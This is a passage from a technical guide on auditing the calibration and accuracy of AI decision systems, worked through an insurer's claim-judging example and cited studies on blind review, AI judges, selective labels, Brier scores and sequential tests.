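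Claims handlers' overrides provide plentiful labels quickly, but they show only that the handler disagreed with the system, and the handler may be mistaken. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in some cases and not in others. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 24.5% when the judge had. The judge's error rate did not change. An insurer therefore can't conclude from a similar fall in its override rate that its system has improved.

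These sources fail in different ways, so each label needs a record of where it came from. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, which gives consensus recommendations for medical data, recommends describing who created the labels and how, and warning readers where the labels depended on someone's discretion. For the insurer, that means storing each label's source and date, who assigned it, and whether that person had seen the system's answer.

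### Expert review, and why it should be blind

When no event settles whether a claim was covered, the insurer can ask an expert to decide it again. Shen and colleagues used expert assessments for patients whose outcomes were unknowable. Three to five specialists read a summary of each case and chose one of seven ranges for the chance that the patient would have recovered. The researchers treat these answers as informed opinion rather than truth, and score models separately on patients with known outcomes and those with only expert guesses. Separate scoring matters because models that ranked the known cases about equally well gave quite different probabilities for the others. The insurer could likewise keep claims that a court or a document settled separate from those that experts only believed were covered.

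Experts are much less useful as a check if they have seen the system's answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far this can distort an evaluation. They had 410 paid annotators label themes in quotations from community discussions, with five people on each quotation and a majority vote deciding each label. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and were free to reject them. GPT-4's own answers scored 0.47 out of 1 when graded against the unaided labels. The same answers scored 0.79 against the labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions.

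Those annotators weren't specialists, and the themes were open to interpretation, so the effect may be smaller for an experienced claims assessor reading a policy, but expertise doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and about a third of the later ones wrong.

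In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing it. So a reviewer who sees the AI's answer may well be more accurate on average, and the insurer might want that for handling claims. For an audit, though, showing reviewers the AI's answer is a bad idea, because their remaining mistakes will tend to match the system's and the audit will miss those errors.

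Showing reviewers the confidence value can also bias which mistakes they find. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, clinicians who saw a low AI confidence agreed with the system less and took longer over the case. If reviewers search hard for mistakes at 0.60 and glance at the claims marked 0.95, they will find more of the mistakes at 0.60. If they miss half of the 200 errors among the insurer's highest-confidence travel judgements, that band will appear to be 90% right instead of 80%. Reviewers' trust in the confidence values would then make those values look better calibrated than they are.

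Reviewers are unlikely to notice this. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles before and after seeing an AI label. When the AI label was completely wrong, their agreement with the reference labels fell from 26% to 18%, yet they felt more confident after AI help whether the AI was right or wrong. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moves towards the confidence an AI displays, and that the shift can persist after the AI is gone. Handlers who see the system's confidence values every day may therefore review less independently than colleagues from another department, even when the values are hidden during review.

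In a blind review, the reviewer gets the claim file as it stood when the system judged it, without the output, the confidence value, the reason record or the handler's decision. The stored document references make this possible. The sample should mix refusals with approvals, or reviewers will soon guess the system's output. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a medical version, in which ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. The suggested diagnoses and orders came at random from one of two models or the treating clinician, and the reviewers weren't told which.

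Blind reviewers also make mistakes, and might overlook a clause that the system found. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision. The insurer can do the same by locking the reviewer's verdict before showing the system's answer, then recording any change of mind separately. A second blind reviewer can settle the claims on which the first reviewer and the system disagree. The second reviewer should also check a random sample of the claims on which they agree, because rechecking only the apparent errors can only lower the error count.

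### AI models as judges

A human reviewer might need half an hour for a travel claim, while an AI model can read all 2,000 in an afternoon. But the AI judge may make the same mistakes as the system it is judging, since models from different suppliers often fail on the same questions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists biases in AI judges toward longer answers, answers in a certain position, the judge's own output, and answers with citations, even invented ones.

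The prompt can also bias an AI judge's verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a judge a few worked examples before it marked answers to questions about videos, and varied only how many of the examples ended in "accept". With mostly accepted examples, the judge's estimate of accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points on one set of questions and 15.6 on another. Mostly rejected examples did not cause a comparable fall. Auditors can address this with little effort by balancing the examples, averaging results over at least four different selections of them, and comparing the results with human verdicts.

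An auditor can correct for a judge's errors after measuring them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates two rates on a small set of outputs that people have labelled, namely how often the judge accepts right outputs and how often it accepts wrong ones. The same two rates give a simple correction:

share right = (share accepted − acceptance rate for wrong outputs) / (acceptance rate for right outputs − acceptance rate for wrong outputs)

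Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the insurer's right judgements and 40% of its wrong ones. On travel claims it accepts 1,269 of the 1,410 right judgements and 236 of the 590 wrong ones. That is 1,505 of the 2,000 judgements, or 75.25%. The correction gives (0.7525 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.705, which is the true share of right judgements.

Without the correction, this judge overstates accuracy on the travel claims and understates it on the household claims, where it would give 84% instead of 88%. The measured gap between the two contexts would be nine points, when the real gap is about 18. An imperfect judge with the same error rates in every context always shrinks such gaps, which is a problem for an audit meant to find them.

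The error rates may also differ between groups of outputs. A judge biased toward confident-sounding prose could accept a larger share of the wrong answers given at 0.95 confidence than of those given at 0.60, and rates measured on household claims may not hold for travel claims. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version that allows rates to differ by group, but it needs human labels for each group.

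### When only some outputs have outcomes

*Selective outcomes* are outcome labels that exist for only some outputs, because the decision or the workflow determined which ones anyone checked. Under the threshold rule described earlier, the insurer's system acts alone on travel claims when its confidence is at least 0.95 and sends the rest to handlers. If the insurer checks only the claims sent to handlers, it finds 390 errors and misses the 200 in claims the system handled alone, which are about a third of all errors.

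The checked claims are 61% right, which is below the true figure of 70.5%. If an analyst tries to correct for this by assuming that the unchecked claims are 95% right, in line with their confidence values, the overall estimate becomes 78%, which is too high. The analyst could not detect either error from the checked claims alone.

Appeals leave the error rate even more uncertain. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,000 claims, customers appeal against 100 of the refusals, and the ombudsman overturns 40. Then 40 refusals were wrong, 60 were right, and the other 900 are unknown. The error rate could be anywhere from 4%, if all 900 were right, to 94%, if all 900 were wrong, and the appeals alone can't narrow that range. People are most likely to quote 40%, but that is the error rate only among the refusals that customers appealed against.

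The insurer needs an assumption or more data to narrow the range. If it assumes that refusals were wrong no more often for customers who didn't appeal than for those who did, the upper limit falls to 40%. The assumption is plausible for customers who know their rights, but much less plausible for those who are seriously ill or can't read the refusal letter.

Another approach is to reweight the appeals by recorded facts, such as claim size. Say 200 of the refusals concerned large claims, with 80 appeals and 36 overturned, while 800 concerned small claims, with 20 appeals and four overturned. The overturn rates are 45% and 20%. Applying each rate to all the refusals in its group gives 90 + 160 = 250 wrong refusals, or 25%. This estimate is right only if, among claims of similar size, wrong refusals are as likely to be appealed as correct ones. That probably isn't true, because customers know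 things about their illness that aren't in the file.

A random sample needs no such assumption. If the insurer draws 90 of the 900 unappealed refusals at random and a blind reviewer finds nine wrong, the estimate is that 90 of the 900 were wrong. Adding the 40 found through appeals gives an error rate of 13% across all refusals, with a margin of five or six percentage points either way. This narrows the range from 90 points to about 11.

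*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem the name computer scientists use. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them. The paper proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. For example, one judge might release 90% of defendants and another 80% of a similar group. An algorithm ranks the defendants the lenient judge released by risk, and the analyst removes the riskiest until the release rate is 80%. Everyone left has a known outcome, so the analyst can compare their failure rate with that of the defendants the stricter judge released. The method can't assess an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did.

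*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same asymmetry at a company that made small loans. When an officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, repayment data showed which was right. When an officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment data because no loan was made. If these refusals make up 10% of all applications, the difference between the AI's error rate and the officers' could fall anywhere in a 20-percentage-point range, because each refusal is an error by either the AI or the officer.

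Ben-Michael and colleagues learn more from the data by randomising who sees the AI's advice. They prove that in a trial like the one in Dane County, an analyst can calculate exactly how much the advice changes the human error rate, even if the error rates with and without advice are both unknown. For the AI acting alone, the trial gives only upper and lower limits. The insurer could copy the design by hiding the system's output from handlers on a random half of their claims. It would learn whether the output helps handlers, but not how often the system is right alone.

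Later work states its choice of assumptions more explicitly. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when outcomes are missing. Without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing, they derive limits for certain measures of error. If the recorded facts fully explain which outcomes are missing, they get a single estimate. They warn that accuracy figures in the documents required by the EU's AI Act may be wrong if they are based only on observed outcomes.

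Reweighting also works only if every kind of case has some chance of being checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) reports that this rarely holds, because some cases look so clear that every expert decides them the same way and their outcomes never appear. A threshold rule creates the same gap by design, since outputs at 0.95 confidence are never checked and no formula can recover their outcomes.

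### Drawing the sample

The insurer therefore needs random checks in every confidence band, including the one where the system acts alone. As with the sample of full log entries, software should pick the claims when the system produces the output, and store the probability with which it picked each one. Claims with missing or messy files have to stay in the sample, since replacing them with tidier ones would remove the cases the system is most likely to get wrong.

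The probabilities matter because the auditor may want to check some bands more heavily than others. Here is a possible result from 200 blind checks on travel claims.

| Confidence value | Judgements | Checked | Selection probability | Found right | Estimated right in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 67 | 0.067 | 54 | 806 |
| 0.80 | 600 | 73 | 0.122 | 47 | 386 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 60 | 0.150 | 33 | 220 |

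Each checked claim counts for one divided by its selection probability. A checked claim with a confidence of 0.95 represents about 15 claims, and one with a confidence of 0.60 represents about seven. The weighted estimate is 1,412 right out of 2,000, or 70.6%. Without weights, the 134 right answers among 200 checks would give 67%, because low-confidence claims are overrepresented in the sample. If the insurer had lost the selection probabilities, it could still work them out from the size of each band, but this may be impossible with a more complicated sampling rule.

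The numbers of checks in the table come from a standard rule for getting the most precise overall estimate from a fixed budget. It assigns checks in proportion to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of outputs in the band and p is the share expected to be right. The square root is largest when p is 0.5, so the rule favours bands where the result is hard to predict. The insurer doesn't know p before it has checked anything, and may be tempted to use the recorded confidence. That gives the 67, 73 and 60 above. The true shares of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55 would have called for 90, 65 and 45.

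| Plan for 200 checks | At 0.95 | At 0.80 | At 0.60 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, ignoring bands | about 100 | about 60 | about 40 | 0.0322 |
| In proportion to band size | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.0314 |
| Planned from recorded confidence | 67 | 73 | 60 | 0.0323 |
| Planned from true shares | 90 | 65 | 45 | 0.0313 |

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Planning from the confidence values does slightly worse than ignoring the bands, because the system's overconfidence makes the 0.95 band appear to contain very few errors, so it gets too few checks. Sampling each band in proportion to its size is almost as good as the ideal plan and requires no guess. The insurer can switch to the formula once a first round of checks has measured the share of correct outputs in each band.

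An audit that has to show that errors are rare needs more checks than people expect. Suppose the insurer wants to show that fewer than 1% of its refusals of emergency treatment are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding no error in n random cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 random checks without an error show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. A plan that allows for one error needs 473 checks. The insurer must choose a plan beforehand, because adding cases whenever an error turns up makes a false pass more likely.

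At this level, the reviewers' own mistakes can determine the result. A reviewer who wrongly marks 2% of correct refusals as errors would record about six errors in 299 cases, even if the system had made none.

### Using confidence values to save checks

Since the log holds a confidence value for every output, an auditor can combine all of those values with the few outcomes that people have checked. The *difference estimator* does this in two steps:

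estimated share right = mean confidence over all outputs + mean of (outcome − confidence) over the checked outputs

The outcome is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. The mean confidence of the 2,000 travel judgements is 0.835. In a random sample, the outcomes will average about 0.13 less than the confidence values, so the estimated share of right outputs is 0.835 − 0.13 = 0.705. The system's overconfidence raises the mean confidence and the amount subtracted from it equally, so it cancels out.

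Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this idea for machine learning under the name *Prediction-Powered Inference*, with methods that also cover medians and regression. The estimator for a mean is older. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that survey statisticians already knew it as the difference estimator, and another paper from the same year is titled *PPI is the Difference Estimator*. The method assumes nothing about the quality of the predictions. Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

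The gain is small for the travel claims. With 200 random checks, the standard error is √(0.705 × 0.295 / 200) = 0.0322 without the confidence values and 0.0316 with them. The insurer could get the same precision from 192 checks with the confidence values as from 200 without them, which is about 4% fewer. An auditor who has already sampled by confidence band gains nothing more, because every claim in a band has the same confidence value, so the two terms cancel.

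Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule for when the saving is worthwhile. If the unchecked outputs greatly outnumber the checked ones, and the auditor multiplies the predictions by a suitable weight, the share of checks saved is roughly the square of the correlation between prediction and outcome. For travel claims the correlation is 0.22, so the best weight, about 0.74, would raise the saving only to 4.7%. For household claims, where the confidence values better separate right outputs from wrong ones, the saving would be about 13%. A squared correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of checks.

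Calibrated confidence values could save the insurer at most 29% of the checks on travel claims. A system that picks the likelier of two verdicts shouldn't have a confidence below 0.5, because it would then pick the other one. Of the 2,000 judgements, 1,410 were right. The most informative calibrated record would therefore give 820 judgements a confidence of 1.0, all of them right, and the other 1,180 a confidence of 0.5, half of them right.

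A separate AI judge isn't bound by this limit, because it can reject the system's verdict. If the judge described earlier, which accepts 90% of right judgements and 40% of wrong ones, read all 2,000 travel claims, its verdicts would cut the number of human checks needed by about 28%. A judge that accepted only 10% of wrong judgements would cut it by about 60%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes an invented case in which a student tests whether a plain-writing feature improves an AI tool. The AI judge rates long answers more highly and the feature shortens them, so the judge's verdicts show no effect. Correcting the result with randomly chosen human labels shows that the feature helps.

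The checked outputs must be a random sample, or one with known selection probabilities. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a weighted version for the second kind of sample, which the insurer would need if it checked some languages or claim types more heavily. Appeals can't serve as the checked cases. Song and colleagues show that when unrecorded facts influence which outcomes are known, every method they tested gives a biased answer, including the plain average of the labelled cases.

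Predictions are also a poor fit for very small samples. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for bell-shaped data, predictions help only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checks. With 20 checks the threshold is 0.24, just above the travel log's correlation of 0.22. The formula is only a guide here, because the insurer's outcomes are right or wrong rather than bell-shaped, but an auditor with 20 checks might as well take their average.

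The auditor also has to keep the checked claims used for the estimate separate from any used to adjust the confidence values. Suppose the insurer fits a recalibration formula to 200 checked claims, applies it to the whole log, and then uses the same 200 claims to correct the adjusted values. The formula fits those claims better than it fits the rest, so the errors among them look too small and the stated margin of error is too narrow. The insurer can avoid this by fitting the formula to last quarter's checked claims and using this quarter's for the estimate.

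## Scoring the record within one decision context

Once the insurer knows which judgements were right, it can score its log. Across all 10,000 judgements, each confidence value is within two percentage points of the share that were right. Judgements with confidence values of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 were right 93.3%, 78.1% and 60.0% of the time. A manager who saw only these figures would not know that one in five of the travel-claim judgements at 0.95 was wrong.

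### Calibration error and what pooling hides

The most common summary of such gaps is the *expected calibration error*. An auditor sorts the outputs into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share right in each band, and averages the gaps without regard to their sign. Larger bands count for more:

calibration error = sum over bands of (outputs in band / all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

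Half of the travel judgements have a confidence of 0.95 and a gap of 0.15. Another 30% have a confidence of 0.80 and the same gap, and the remaining 20% have a confidence of 0.60 and a gap of 0.05. The calibration error is therefore 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13.

| Confidence value | Right, pooled | Right, household | Right, travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
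| 0.80 | 78.1% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.60 | 60.0% | 62.0% | 55.0% |
| Calibration error | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.13 |

The pooled error is close to the household error partly because household claims make up 80% of the log, and partly because the two contexts err in opposite directions. At 0.95, household claims had 50 more right judgements than their confidence implied (4,800 instead of 4,750), and travel claims had 150 fewer (800 instead of 950). Together they were 100 short out of 6,000, a gap of 1.7 points. At 0.60, household claims had 20 too many and travel claims 20 too few, so the pooled gap is zero even though neither context is calibrated there. Averaging the two contexts' errors, weighted by number of claims, gives 0.037, more than twice the pooled figure.

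Language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a log that mixes the two may look well calibrated only because these errors cancel out.

Calibration error doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues also report average confidence minus accuracy. This is +0.13 for travel claims and −0.014 for household claims. A *reliability diagram* shows the direction of the error in each confidence band by plotting the share of correct outputs against confidence. Calibrated bands lie on the diagonal and overconfident ones below it. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends placing each point at the band's average confidence, because placing it at the band's midpoint can mislead when most of the outputs are near one end of the band.

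### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the squared penalty described earlier, averaged over all outputs. A correct judgement made with 0.95 confidence has a penalty of 0.0025, and a wrong one has a penalty of 0.9025. A system that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The insurer's system scores 0.0906 on household claims and 0.216 on travel claims.

A 1973 formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, set out in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), splits the score into three parts:

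Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) starts its derivation with a single confidence band. If the confidence is p and the share of right judgements is q, the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). For travel judgements at 0.95, of which 80% are right, the penalty is 0.0225 + 0.16 = 0.1825. The insurer could remove the 0.0225 by changing the confidence value to 0.80, but the 0.16 would remain because right and wrong judgements would still have the same value.

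*Reliability* is the average of (p − q)² over all outputs. Despite the name, a high value is bad. *Uncertainty* is a(1 − a), where a is the overall share right. *Resolution* is the average of (q − a)², so it is high when outputs in some bands are right much more often than those in others. The average of q(1 − q) equals uncertainty minus resolution, which completes the formula.

For the insurer, the results are:

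Household: 0.0906 = 0.0002 − 0.0133 + 0.1037

Travel: 0.216 = 0.0185 − 0.0102 + 0.2080

Recalibration can lower the score by at most the reliability term. It would reduce the score for travel claims from 0.216 to about 0.198, but would make almost no difference for household claims. Recalibration can't increase resolution. For that, the insurer needs a confidence value that better separates right judgements from wrong ones, perhaps from a different method or better evidence about each claim.

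Uncertainty is the score the system would get if it gave every output the same confidence, equal to the overall share right. On travel claims, a constant confidence of 0.705 would have scored 0.208, which is better than the system's actual 0.216. The system's confidence values for travel claims carry some information, but overconfidence worsens the score more than that information improves it.

In weather forecasting, uncertainty depends on the climate, which forecasters can't change, but in the insurer's log it depends on the system's own accuracy. A system that was right on only 11.75% of household claims would have the same uncertainty as this one, which was right on 88.25%. The auditor should therefore report accuracy next to the Brier score.

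Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against comparing Brier scores across populations with different rates of the event, and against treating a low score as proof of good calibration. In one simulation, perfect predictions for a population with widely spread risks had a median score of 0.167, while predictions biased upwards by 0.1 for a population with mostly low risks scored 0.064. The insurer's two scores differ by 0.126, of which 0.104 comes from uncertainty. Attributing the whole gap to calibration would greatly exaggerate the difference in calibration.

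### Intervals and tests

Most organisations have outcomes for only a sample of their outputs. Suppose an auditor checks 40 random travel judgements logged at 0.95 confidence and finds 32 right. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small samples, gives a 95% range of about 65% to 90% for the true share of correct judgements. The system is therefore overconfident, because its stated confidence of 95% is well above that range. But the true share could be 70% or 85%, which might require different thresholds. Narrowing the range to about five points either way would take around 250 checks in this confidence band alone.

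A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) describes an audit of AI-judge records on synthetic care reports in which only 22 of 47 cases had a usable final review. Even if all 22 judgments had been right, the Wilson interval for accuracy would have extended down to 85%. All 22 cases also came from one cohort, and no formula based on the number of cases can account for that.

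The usual formulas also assume that the checked outputs are independent. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the unit of sampling, because several answers to the same prompt often share a mistake. If the insurer's system judged one claim three times as new documents came in, the auditor should keep those three judgements together when calculating an interval, because one misread policy could otherwise count as three separate pieces of evidence.

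An auditor can test all the bands at once with a method the statistician David Spiegelhalter published in 1986. As *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) explains, it starts by splitting the Brier score into two parts, one of which averages zero if the confidence values are calibrated. The test compares the observed score with the score the system would get on average if every confidence value were exactly right:

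z = (observed Brier score − expected Brier score) / standard error

The expected score is the average of p(1 − p) over all N outputs. The standard error is √(Σ(1 − 2p)²p(1 − p)) / N. For a calibrated system and a large sample, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

| | Household | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Observed Brier score | 0.0906 | 0.2163 |
| Expected if calibrated | 0.0997 | 0.1198 |
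| Standard error | 0.0022 | 0.0044 |
| z | −4.1 | 22 |

Travel and household claims both fail the test. Travel claims score much worse than their confidence values imply. Household claims score slightly better because the system is underconfident about them, but no household band is off by more than two points, which would hardly matter to anyone handling a claim.

The household result is significant because there are 8,000 judgements. With a random sample of 200 and the same gaps, household claims would pass, with a z of about −0.65, but travel claims would still fail, with a z of about 7. Lane notes that any real system will fail if the sample is large enough, because none matches a theoretical distribution exactly. A failed test therefore shows that a gap is unlikely to be chance, but doesn't show that anyone should act on it.

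To judge whether a gap is important, the insurer should set a tolerance before looking at the results. It might decide that a gap of up to three points is acceptable at 0.95, then check whether the whole interval is within that tolerance. For household judgements the interval runs from about 95.4% to 96.5%, so they pass. The travel judgements, of which 32 out of 40 were right, fail because even the top of their interval is below 92%.

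Spiegelhalter's test can also miss miscalibration. It multiplies each gap by 1 − 2p, so a gap at 0.95 counts 4.5 times as much as one at 0.60, and a gap at 0.50 doesn't count at all. Overconfidence in one band can cancel underconfidence in another. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) compares Spiegelhalter's test with the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which squares the gaps so they can't cancel. But the Hosmer-Lemeshow result depends on how the auditor groups the outputs.

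### Choosing a threshold

The insurer cares about calibration mainly because it uses confidence values to choose which claims a person sees. If the system acts alone at a confidence threshold of 0.95, it handles 62.5% of household claims with a 4% error rate and 50% of travel claims with a 20% error rate. A *risk-coverage curve* shows how coverage, the share of outputs handled automatically, and risk, the error rate among those outputs, change with the threshold.

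| Lowest confidence handled automatically | Household coverage | Household risk | Travel coverage | Travel risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 62.5% | 4.0% | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.80 | 87.5% | 8.0% | 80% | 25.6% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 11.8% | 100% | 29.5% |

No threshold gets the travel risk below 20% without stopping automation. Recalibration doesn't help. Dey and colleagues show that a correction that preserves the order of the confidence values leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged, because the curve depends only on that order. After recalibration, the top travel band would contain the same 1,000 claims, although a threshold of 0.90 would now send them to a person.

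The right threshold depends on the costs of error. Suppose a handler's review costs €20 and a wrong automatic judgement costs €200, and assume for now that handlers correct every error. Automation is worthwhile if the chance of an error multiplied by €200 is less than €20, so the chance must be below 10%. In general:

threshold = 1 − cost of review / cost of an error

In this example, the minimum accuracy for automation is 0.90. Household judgements recorded at 0.95 meet it, with an expected error cost of €8 each. Travel judgements recorded at 0.95 do not, because their expected error cost is €40 each. A rule based on the recorded values would automate all 1,000 of these travel judgements, at an expected error cost of €40,000, while reviewing them would cost €20,000.

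The insurer should apply the 10% limit to each band, not to the average of everything it automates. Lowering the threshold for household claims to 0.80 would automate another 2,000 claims, which have an error rate of 18%. Their errors would cost €72,000, while reviewing the claims would cost €40,000. The change would still pass if the limit applied to the average, because household claims at 0.80 and above have a combined error rate of 8%.

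Handlers also make mistakes. If they caught only half of the errors among the 1,000 travel claims, the insurer would pay €20,000 for the reviews and another €20,000 for the errors they missed. The total would equal the cost of automation. To set a threshold properly, the insurer needs to measure how often its handlers correct the system's errors.

Different errors also have different costs. If wrongly refusing emergency treatment costs €10,000, the threshold for such refusals is 0.998. None of the system's three grades comes near that, so a person should review every such refusal. The insurer's table can't show how often refusals were wrong, because it counts wrong refusals and wrong payments together. An auditor who wants to set separate thresholds has to count the two errors separately first.

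The insurer should choose a threshold on one set of claims and test it on another, as with a recalibration formula. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) keeps a separate audit sample for this purpose.

### How a good calibration score can mislead

The insurer's three confidence values can each serve as a band, but most systems produce many values, so the auditor has to choose the bands. Suppose a system gives 100 outputs a confidence of 0.72, of which 82 are right, and another 100 a confidence of 0.78, of which 68 are right. In a single band from 0.70 to 0.80, average confidence and the share right are both 75%, so the calibration error is zero. Splitting the band at 0.75 gives an error of 0.10. The insurer's three grades may hide similar errors, because its software rounded the stated numbers to those grades and discarded the originals.

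Narrow confidence bands make the calibration error noisier. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system produces 200 outputs, each with an 80% chance of being right. With two bands of 100, chance alone produces an average calibration error of about 0.03. With ten bands of 20, the average is about 0.07, because the formula ignores the signs of the gaps, so random gaps can't cancel. An auditor should therefore fix the bands in advance, use the same ones for every context, and report how many outputs each contains. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bands plus one for a confidence of exactly 1.0, which kept claims of complete certainty separate from other confidences of 0.90 and above.

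A supplier can also game the calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a system can push it towards zero by always predicting its overall accuracy. If the insurer's system gave all 10,000 judgements a confidence of 0.847, its overall accuracy, its pooled calibration error would be zero, but the values would be as useless as the constant 0.7 described earlier, because any threshold would automate either every claim or none. The pooled AUROC would fall from 0.73 to 0.50, and the pooled Brier score would rise from 0.116 to 0.130.

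Scoring each context separately would expose a supplier that used 0.847 for every claim, because that value is too high for travel claims and too low for household claims. It wouldn't expose a supplier that used 0.8825 for household claims and 0.705 for travel claims. A target for calibration error should therefore come with a target for the Brier score or AUROC. The Brier score is harder to game because, as explained earlier, it rewards honest values.

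A system's confidence values can be honestly reported and calibrated even when it fails in a predictable way. Dey and colleagues describe a system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. Its calibration error is zero, but its wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. Someone who looked at the wrong answers could find the pattern quickly, but no adjustment of the 0.8 would reveal it, because right and wrong answers have the same value. To find such patterns, an auditor has to compare errors with other recorded facts, such as the language of the documents.

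### Searching subgroups and checking a growing log

Searching for patterns can also produce misleading results. Suppose 120 of the 200 errors among the 1,000 travel judgements at 0.95 came from 300 claims with foreign-language letters. An analyst who notices this might move those claims into a new context called "special documents" and report that the remaining 700 were 88.6% right. The system's record on travel claims at 0.95 is still 80%, because it handled all 1,000 claims the same way. The discovery is still useful, and the insurer may well want to send claims with foreign-language letters to a person.

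Recording contexts in advance prevents this, and the auditor should also set the measures and minimum group size in advance. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) did this for software that predicts early on whether an AI agent's task will succeed. One of its criteria for further investigation required at least three models to each have 20 or more decisions and a calibration gap of at least 0.10. The audit also reported a pooled result but excluded it from every per-model count and criterion, so that a good average could not offset bad results for individual models.

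Testing many subgroups produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 independent subgroups of a calibrated system at the 5% level, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each subgroup fails only if its result would occur by chance less than 0.25% of the time. This makes real problems in small subgroups harder to detect. The auditor can instead treat a surprising subgroup as a lead and test it alone on the next quarter's claims.

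The same problem arises when someone tests a growing log repeatedly. Suppose the insurer tests calibration on its travel claims at the 5% level after each new batch of outcomes and raises an alarm at the first significant result. Even if the system is perfectly calibrated, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five equally spaced tests and 25% after 20. If the insurer continues indefinitely, a false alarm is practically certain.

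A *sequential test* lets an auditor check the results as often as they like. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that at least 95% of judgements made with 0.95 confidence are right. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and checks randomly chosen judgements one at a time. Each right judgement multiplies the stake by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.20/0.05, or 4. If exactly 95% of judgements are right, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.80/0.95) + 0.05 × 4 = 1, so the stake isn't expected to grow. If more than 95% are right, it is expected to shrink.

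The auditor can check the stake every day and reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the claim is true, the chance that this ever happens, causing a false alarm, is at most 5%. With 32 judgements right and eight wrong, the stake is 0.84³² × 4⁸, or about 268 using the unrounded multiplier, so the auditor would already have stopped. If 80% of judgements are really right, stopping takes about 25 judgements on average.

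The auditor must choose the bets in advance. The 0.80 in the multipliers is a guess at the true share right, and a poor guess makes the test slower but doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm. Dey and colleagues average over five sizes of bet so that they don't rely on one guess. They use the method on a fixed batch of outcomes to decide whether a recalibration formula really lowers the Brier score. In 43% of 47,400 replayed trials, the betting test accepted a formula that did better on separate test data, compared with 15% for a more conservative standard test.

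### Audits of a hospital's stored predictions

Hospitals have audited live systems in this way. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, supplied by the hospital records software company Epic, scored every adult patient at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham every 15 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score describes the risk of an event rather than the model's confidence in an answer, but auditors can evaluate both in the same way.

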